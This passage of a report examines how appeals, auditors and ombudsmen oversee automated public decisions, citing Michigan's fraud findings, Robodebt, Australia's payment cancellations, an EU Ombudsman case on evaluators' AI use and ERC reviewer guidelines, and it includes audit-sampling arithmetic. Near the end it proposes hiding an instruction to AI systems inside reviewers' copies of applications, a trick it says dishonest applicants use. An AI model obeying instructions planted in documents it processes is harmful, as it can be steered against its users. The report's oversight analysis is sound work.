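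The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the claim began. An earlier ruling had limited the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022), so many others could not share in the settlement.

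### Whether individual appeals correct a system

Michigan's own review shows how many errors appeals can miss. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. Between October 2013 and August 2015, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases. Staff reviewed another 62,784 in which the person had not appealed.

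| How the agency first decided the case | Cases without an appeal | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Appeals reached only about 7% of the cases, and roughly 44,000 mistaken fraud findings would have stood if nobody had reviewed the rest. A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed in the latest part of the review had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Involving an investigator nearly halved the error rate, but it remained very high.

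One common fault was averaging income. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one group of reversals to averaged quarterly wages. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. It spread people's annual income from tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported while claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits with no income for the other half. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so it produces a debt for the half-year in which they earned nothing.

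According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Repayments, cancelled debts and later compensation have cost the government about A$2.4 billion.

This should have been an easy case for individual appeals. The tribunal was free to use and decided each case afresh. It did not need to see the software, because it only had to notice that there was no evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight. Tribunal members identified the flaw and ruled against the scheme in around 210 decisions, and the people who got those rulings had their cases put right.

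The scheme continued regardless. Carney calculates that only about 400 debts, roughly one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. People first had to go through two internal reviews, and officials sometimes avoided making the final decision that would have let them appeal. The government did not appeal against any of the 210 rulings. First-level hearings were private and their reasons unpublished, so an appeal would have made the argument public and could have produced a ruling that applied to everyone. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the government had deliberately avoided this. The Federal Court declared a debt of this kind unlawful in November 2019, more than three years after the scheme began.

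So appeals corrected individual errors but left the system running. Parliament has since tried to make appeals help correct systemic problems too. Under legislation passed in 2024, the tribunal can publish anonymised versions of important decisions, and its president must tell ministers, departments or an advisory council about systemic problems. When a matter is referred to the council, the department concerned has three months to report what it has done.

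The early results are mixed. The first referral concerned how officials had assigned earnings to fortnights, a different fault from averaging. The department had paused recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly after the tribunal's ruling, but the advisory council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney considers the reforms a real advance, but they still depend on enough cases reaching the tribunal. Robodebt generated 20,000 debts a week. If one in 2,000 were appealed, each week's debts would lead to only ten appeals, spread among many tribunal members.

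Better records would make those ten easier to connect. The department had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so finding them for the Royal Commission meant searching debt files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. If every decision contained the fingerprint of the rubric and software behind it, the tribunal's registry could find related appeals by searching for that fingerprint. A board that found the draft rubric in case 417 could publish the fingerprint 9c41…, and every applicant with a copy of their record could check whether the fund had used the same rubric on them.

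### What a human reviewer may change

Human review helps only if the reviewer has the power and the information to change the result. Idaho used to have staff reconsider the tool's figures, and 62% of reconsidered budgets went up before the state abolished that process. People who ask for reconsideration probably have stronger cases than average, but the increases still suggest that staff could see needs the software had missed. Under the later system, a hearing officer could only uphold a care plan decision or send it back.

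In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to offer people affected by "high-impact" AI timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions on access to benefits. Agencies can use an existing appeals process. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement in some circumstances.

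The memorandum doesn't require agencies to give the reviewer the model's version, the prompt or the log. It also binds only federal agencies, so it would not have applied directly to the state-run systems in Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan.

Australia has moved towards giving reviewers less to decide. When its home-care programme for older people began on 1 November 2025, assessors entered their findings into a standard tool, and an algorithm turned the answers into a funding level that the assessors could not override. A person can ask for a review and then go to the tribunal. A reviewer can correct a wrong answer, such as whether somebody can climb stairs. But a tribunal that stands in for the original decision-maker is bound by the same legislation, so where binding rules fix how answers become a funding level, it cannot choose a higher level even if the result seems inadequate.

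The National Disability Insurance Scheme has planned a similar change. Legislation passed in 2024 provides for budgets calculated by a set method from an assessment of a person's needs, and the government originally intended to start using them in mid-2026. Press reports in December 2025 said that under these plans the tribunal could send a person for another assessment but could not rewrite the plan or restore funding itself. Idaho's hearing officers have similarly limited power.

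A reviewer who can correct only the inputs has even more reason to confirm which version of the tool produced the result. If the agency ran an unapproved version, its calculation did not follow the binding method, and the reviewer can set that calculation aside without claiming any discretion over the amount.

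## How auditors and ombudsmen examine a whole scheme

If the applicant in case 417 wins, the appeal body will have established which rubric the fund used on one application. An auditor can find out how many of the other 1,199 applications the fund scored the same way, including those that gained from the mistake. National audit offices, ombudsmen and data protection authorities do this work. A small fund may have only an accountancy firm, appointed by its own funder, to do it.

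An auditor can start without a specific suspicion. A court normally wants some reason for doubt before it lets an applicant proceed, but an audit office can choose a scheme because it is new or expensive and demand the documents. An auditor can also compare cases, because they can see every applicant's scores and not just the one set that an applicant gets through an access request. They might notice, for example, that the totals stopped matching the declared weights on 3 July. With the right permissions, an auditor can also send test applications to the fund's scoring system and question the supplier, with whom applicants have no dealings.

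Most auditors, however, cannot change a decision. An audit office reports to a parliament, which may or may not act. The European Ombudsman handles complaints about EU institutions and makes non-binding recommendations, most of which the institutions accept, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. Complaints are free, and the Ombudsman can look beyond the complainant's own problem. Data protection authorities have more power because they can order a body to stop using personal data.

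### Where the powers come from

Legislation gives the established auditors their basic powers, which vary in how far they extend beyond the public body itself.

| Auditor | Legal basis | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors | Article 287 of the EU's founding treaty | Records of EU bodies, and the premises of anyone who receives EU money |
| EU data protection authorities | Article 58 of the GDPR | Information, premises and equipment of the agency and of suppliers that process data for it |
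| US Government Accountability Office | Title 31 of the US Code | Records of federal agencies, with a lawsuit as a last resort |
| Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman | Ombudsman Act 1976 | Documents and answers from anyone likely to have them |
| European Ombudsman | A 2021 EU regulation | Files and staff of EU bodies, but not their suppliers |

A right to see documents may not include a right to run tests, because a model's answer to a new prompt is not a document until someone produces it. Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as originally adopted, partly closes this gap. It lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ask for technical testing of a high-risk system if its documentation is not enough to determine whether somebody broke the law.

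Funding rules can give auditors access to the records of bodies that audit legislation doesn't cover. US federal grant regulations give the awarding agency, its inspector general and the Government Accountability Office access to a recipient's records about the award, though recipients generally have to keep them for only three years. The research council that funded CRANE, for example, could have made access to the network's assessment records a condition of its grant, even if no audit statute covered the network.

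The supplier's duties mostly come from the procurement contract. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells Australian agencies that they remain responsible for an automated system when they hire an outside provider, and that they must manage the contract effectively. Agencies should also be able to document and explain each decision to an oversight body, court or tribunal. An agency cannot do that if its contract leaves the necessary information with the supplier, so the contract needs at least four clauses.

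| Clause | What the supplier agrees to do | What an auditor cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Give notice of every change, and keep a dated list of the models, software and hidden instructions that served the fund | Establish which version scored case 417 |
| Logs | Keep its own logs until the last appeal and audit are over, and hand them over in a readable format | Compare the supplier's account of 14 July with the fund's |
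| Test access | Let the auditor send test prompts through the fund's account, without treating them differently | Check that the service runs the declared model |
| Preserved models | Keep each version in working order, or deposit a copy with a custodian | Run an old assessment again |

These clauses should name the auditor, because otherwise the supplier can argue that a confidentiality clause forbids the fund from sharing anything with the auditor. They should bind the company that hosts the model as well as the company that sells it. They also have to remain in force after the contract ends, since an audit often starts after the fund has moved to another supplier.

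A small fund will struggle to get all this. Scoring 1,200 applications with a commercial model may cost only a few hundred dollars, and no large supplier will keep a retired model running for a customer of that size. Funders could negotiate jointly, or a government purchasing body could negotiate for them. A fund that runs an open-weight model already has a copy, which it can preserve and test without anyone's permission. For many small schemes, this is probably a better reason to choose open weights than the price.

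### An audit of the 1,200 applications

Suppose the audit office examines the whole round in the invented example. It could work through five steps.

1. Reconcile the submissions with the records. Each of the 1,200 receipts should match a score or a recorded withdrawal, and any second run should have an explanation. The auditor also checks the list of payments, because a grant with no matching case is a more serious problem than a missing log entry.
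2. Check the versions against the manifest. A short program can group all 1,200 records by the fingerprints of their model, rubric and software. Suppose 130 of them contain the declared rubric, 3fa0…, and the other 1,070 contain the draft, 9c41…. The change falls at 16:10 on 3 July, when Officer D loaded the draft without approval.
3. Re-check a sample. The log may contain false entries, so the auditor picks cases at random and tests them against other evidence. This means running the model again, extracting the text from the original PDF and comparing it with what the model received, and asking staff what they did.
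4. Trace the human overrides. The auditor lists every score that a person changed, with the officer, the reason and the distance from the pass mark.
5. Report. The auditor states which applications the fund assessed with the wrong rubric and, separately, whose result would have been different.

Steps 1 and 2 cover every case because a computer does them in seconds. They also let the auditor find decisions across the whole scheme that would change under the declared weights, which no appeal could do. Suppose applying those weights to the 1,070 sets of criterion scores turns 41 rejections into passes and 37 passes into rejections. The 37 successful applicants had no reason to complain, and most of the 41 have probably never heard of the draft. The auditor should run those 78 applications again with the declared rubric before naming anyone.

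Overrides take more judgement to assess. If officers changed 60 scores and 22 of the changes lifted an application from just below the threshold of 60 to just above it, the officers may have been doing favours, or they may have conscientiously reviewed borderline cases. To help tell which, auditors can read the recorded reasons and check whether officers looked equally hard at applications just above the threshold. A complete absence of overrides also deserves attention, because an officer who confirmed 400 rejections out of 400, at twenty seconds each, probably gave them little scrutiny. After examining the European Commission's use of AI, the European Ombudsman proposed that working procedures should encourage staff who oversee AI systems to depart from the systems' suggestions in specific situations.

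The report should include the fingerprint of the wrong rubric and a date when the auditor will return to check what the fund has done.

### How many cases to re-check

The size of the sample in step 3 depends on how rare a fault the auditor wants to catch. Let *p* be the share of applications on which the fund departed from its procedure. One application picked at random is unaffected with probability 1 − *p*. If the auditor picks *n* applications independently, all of them are unaffected with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of picking at least one affected application is

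1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an automated assessment departed from its declared procedure in 10% of applications, an auditor who picks 29 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9^29) of including at least one of them. If it departed in only 1%, the auditor needs 299 applications for the same chance.

The formula assumes that the auditor could pick the same application twice. In practice, auditors set each application aside after checking it, so removing an unaffected one raises the share of affected cases among the rest. The difference is small only when the sample is a small part of the round.

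| Affected applications out of 1,200 | Sample for a 95% chance, by the formula | Sample for a 95% chance, without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (10%) | 29 | 29 |
| 12 (1%) | 299 | 264 |
| 1 | 3,594 | 1,140 |

To find a single favour for a friend, the auditor should instead look directly at suspicious cases, such as repeated runs and late overrides.

For large schemes, the total number of claims hardly affects the sample size needed to detect a fault that affects a given share of them. If a fault affects 1% of claims, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim, whether the agency has 24,000 claims or 24 million. But 1% of 24 million is 240,000 claims. To have the same chance of detecting a fault that affects only 2,400 of the 24 million, the auditor would need a sample of about 30,000.

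All these numbers assume that a re-check detects every affected case it examines. If it detects only a proportion *r* of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*. A re-check that detects half of the affected cases needs 59 applications instead of 29 when 10% are affected, and 598 instead of 299 when 1% are. Tests for a substituted model often detect fewer than half when the substitute closely resembles the declared model.

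Based on the earlier figures, a single graphics processor could re-score the whole round in about ten hours, so auditors need sampling mainly for the work that people have to do. If comparing a PDF with its extracted text and reading the reviewer's comments takes 20 minutes per application, a sample of 264 takes 88 hours and all 1,200 take 400.

The auditor should draw the sample only after the fund has lodged the final root of its log, so that nobody can alter the records of the chosen cases. It also helps to include cases from every day and every officer, because faults tend to cluster. A clean sample of 264 doesn't prove that the round was clean, but if 12 or more applications had been affected, the auditor would probably have found one. Three affected cases in a sample of 299 would be consistent with anything from about 4 to about 30 in the whole round.

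### The cancelled payments in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who don't meet requirements such as applying for jobs. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that somebody had to consider a recipient's circumstances before cancelling their payment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations and Services Australia, which runs the payments, did not update their automated systems, which went on cancelling payments without any human discretion from April 2022 until July 2024.

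The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found the agencies' actions "contrary to law", according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The magazine puts the number of job seekers who unlawfully lost payments at 9,642, although other coverage of the investigation gave 964. Anderson said losing this income was likely to have had a profound, if not catastrophic, effect on them.

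A hash, an attestation report or a cryptographic proof would have shown nothing wrong with these decisions, because the software cancelled payments as its designers had intended, under rules that the law no longer allowed. A separate review by Deloitte found the system as a whole "increasingly unstable" and said that this affected its operation. But the unlawful cancellations happened because the design had no step at which a person considered the circumstances.

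The agencies' quality assurance missed the problem for more than two years. Any check that compares decisions with the system's own specification would have missed it even if it covered every case, because *r* in the sampling formula is zero for such a check.

An auditor therefore has to compare the specification with current law, as well as the decisions with the specification. The manifest can make this easier by listing the legal provision behind each rule and the date a lawyer last confirmed it. When a provision is amended, the auditor could then identify which rules need rechecking. Anderson's seven recommendations include better consultation about legislative changes that affect automated systems, yearly training in administrative law, and an active search for automation errors.

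The department's secretary had paused the cancellations in July 2024 after learning of the problem. The department accepted all the recommendations, and it is reviewing each case and paying compensation. The individual reviews are necessary because some people whose payments were cancelled unlawfully might have lost them even if an official had considered their circumstances, and nobody can find that out from the software.

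### The Polish company's complaint

In the Australian case, no person took part in decisions that required human involvement. The European Ombudsman's case 2979/2025/MIK concerned what the people involved may have handed over to a machine.

A company in Poland applied by the 8 November 2023 deadline to the EIC Accelerator, a Horizon Europe programme for start-ups and smaller businesses with innovative products. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA), which runs the programme, sent the proposal to outside experts and then rejected it. The company argued that the experts had delegated their evaluation to third-party AI systems. It also feared that the experts had disclosed business secrets by uploading parts of the proposal. It wanted compensation for any such disclosure and asked for clearer rules.

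The agency contacted the experts. Some admitted using AI, but only to edit their reviews and research background information. The agency then explained to the company why this had not affected the result. The company took the matter to the Ombudsman in October 2025.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in February 2026 with a letter to the agency, published as *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*. She declined to investigate the evaluation itself, the alleged disclosure or the claim for compensation. She thought the agency had explained clearly and reasonably how it evaluated the proposal. The agency had also told the company that it could submit an improved version, and that proposals should not generally contain confidential information unless its restricted use is marked.

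She did open an inquiry into the rules, and included the Commission because it had adopted some of them. She asked to inspect the agency's exchanges with the experts about AI, along with its internal papers on the complaint. The company had no right to see anything the agency marked confidential. She also asked the agency and the Commission seven questions.

1. How had they assessed the risks and opportunities of third-party AI for evaluators?
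2. What rules, if any, governed its use?
3. What other material about AI did evaluators receive?
4. Were they considering explicit terms on AI in evaluators' contracts?
5. Did evaluators have to disclose their use of AI, for example in a questionnaire?
6. Did the agency look into AI use on its own initiative, or only after a complaint?
7. Had it received other complaints of this kind, and how had they ended?

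The sixth question proved to be the important one. By the end of the inquiry, the Commission had specified that experts may use third-party AI only for ancillary tasks and must document it. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, Anjinho called this an improvement but thought it "not optimal" that experts would hand over the documentation only after somebody complained. She suggested that the Commission explore how experts could record their AI use and supply the record proactively. Her office announced the request in *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* on 30 October 2026, almost three years after the company's deadline.

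Her suggestion addresses the weakest point in the case, which is that the evidence of what the experts did came from the experts themselves. An expert who hears from the agency only after a complaint has to rely on memory, and one who let a chatbot write the whole evaluation has a strong reason to admit only to using it for light editing. Neither the agency's explanation nor an inspection of its emails could reveal a chatbot conversation on an expert's personal account. A record made at the time would at least have set down the experts' version before they knew that anyone objected.

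The company got no remedy, but the rules improved for future applicants. That was a reasonable use of the ombudsman's time, since she cannot rescore a proposal. But the point about confidential information seems hard on applicants, because someone who describes an unreleased product to a public funder expects the evaluators to keep it confidential, even if some pages aren't labelled.

### The European Research Council's rules

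The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, takes a stricter view of confidentiality. Its March 2026 guidelines for panel members and remote reviewers, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, forbid reviewers to delegate the evaluation and require them to keep the proposal private. Nine questions and answers apply these two principles to particular uses of AI.

| What a reviewer wants to do | ERC's answer |
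|---|---|
| Upload a proposal, or part of it, to a tool such as ChatGPT | No, because this discloses it to the tool's owner |
| Summarise it with a model on their own computer to save time | No, because understanding the whole proposal is the reviewer's job |
| Have a private tool judge the method or the novelty | No |
| Generate a first draft of the review and then edit it | No, even if the reviewer rewrites it |
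| Check whether the review misses important points | No, because deciding what is important is part of the evaluation |
| Polish or translate the review | Yes, without personal data, text from the proposal or new arguments |
| Expand bullet points into paragraphs | Only with a secure tool, and the notes alone are preferable |
| Search for information on the proposal's topic | Yes, but without entering the proposal's text or bibliography |
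| Use a system on their university's computers | Only if contracts rule out storage, training and outside access, and never to delegate the evaluation |

The two uses that the Polish company's evaluators admitted to, editing and background research, would have been acceptable under the ERC's guidelines if the evaluators had kept the proposal's text out of the tool. The Commission's new rule for experts separates ancillary tasks from evaluation in much the same way. It goes further in one respect, because the ERC doesn't ask reviewers in its guidelines to document or declare what they used.

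It is not always clear what the guidelines allow. Suppose a proposal describes a battery with an unusual cathode, and the reviewer asks a chatbot whether anyone has built one. This is a search for information on the topic, which the guidelines allow. But the answer largely settles whether the idea is new, and the question discloses the idea to the chatbot.

### Undeclared AI use by human assessors

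A reviewer who breaks these rules leaves no trace in the fund's systems. Suppose a panel member pastes an application into a chatbot on their phone, asks for a score, and types the answer into the fund's form. The fund's log shows when they opened the file and the score they entered 25 minutes later, as it would if they had read every page. Secure hardware attests to the software on the fund's server and a cryptographic proof covers the declared model, so neither covers the chatbot. Nobody can rerun the assessment without knowing the chatbot and the prompt, and testing the fund's supplier does not help because the chatbot is another company's product.

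The style of the review is weak evidence too. Reviewers may use AI to polish and translate their own words, so a legitimate review can read like a chatbot's. People who write in a second language would be the most likely to be falsely accused.

A fund could use a trick from dishonest applicants and hide an instruction in the reviewers' copies of an application, telling any AI system to include an odd phrase in its answer. This would catch a reviewer who uploaded the whole file and pasted the answer back without reading it. It would miss one who copied only a few paragraphs or asked only for a score. The fund should warn its reviewers beforehand, and it must not give the altered copies to its own scoring model.

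Interviews are more promising. Within a few days of submission, an auditor could pick some reviews at random and ask the reviewers to explain them, for example why feasibility earned 44 points and what would have earned 60. Reviewers who read the application should be able to answer fairly easily. Those who relied on a good AI summary might also be able to, so the method works best for catching reviewers who put in the least effort.

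The easiest place to start is Anjinho's suggestion that each review come with a short declaration of the tool used, its purpose and any text the reviewer entered. Reviewers could lie, but a false declaration would clearly breach their contract, and the applicant and the auditor would have a specific statement to test. The fund could also provide an approved tool for editing and translation and log every prompt. Most reviewers who want help with their English would probably use it.
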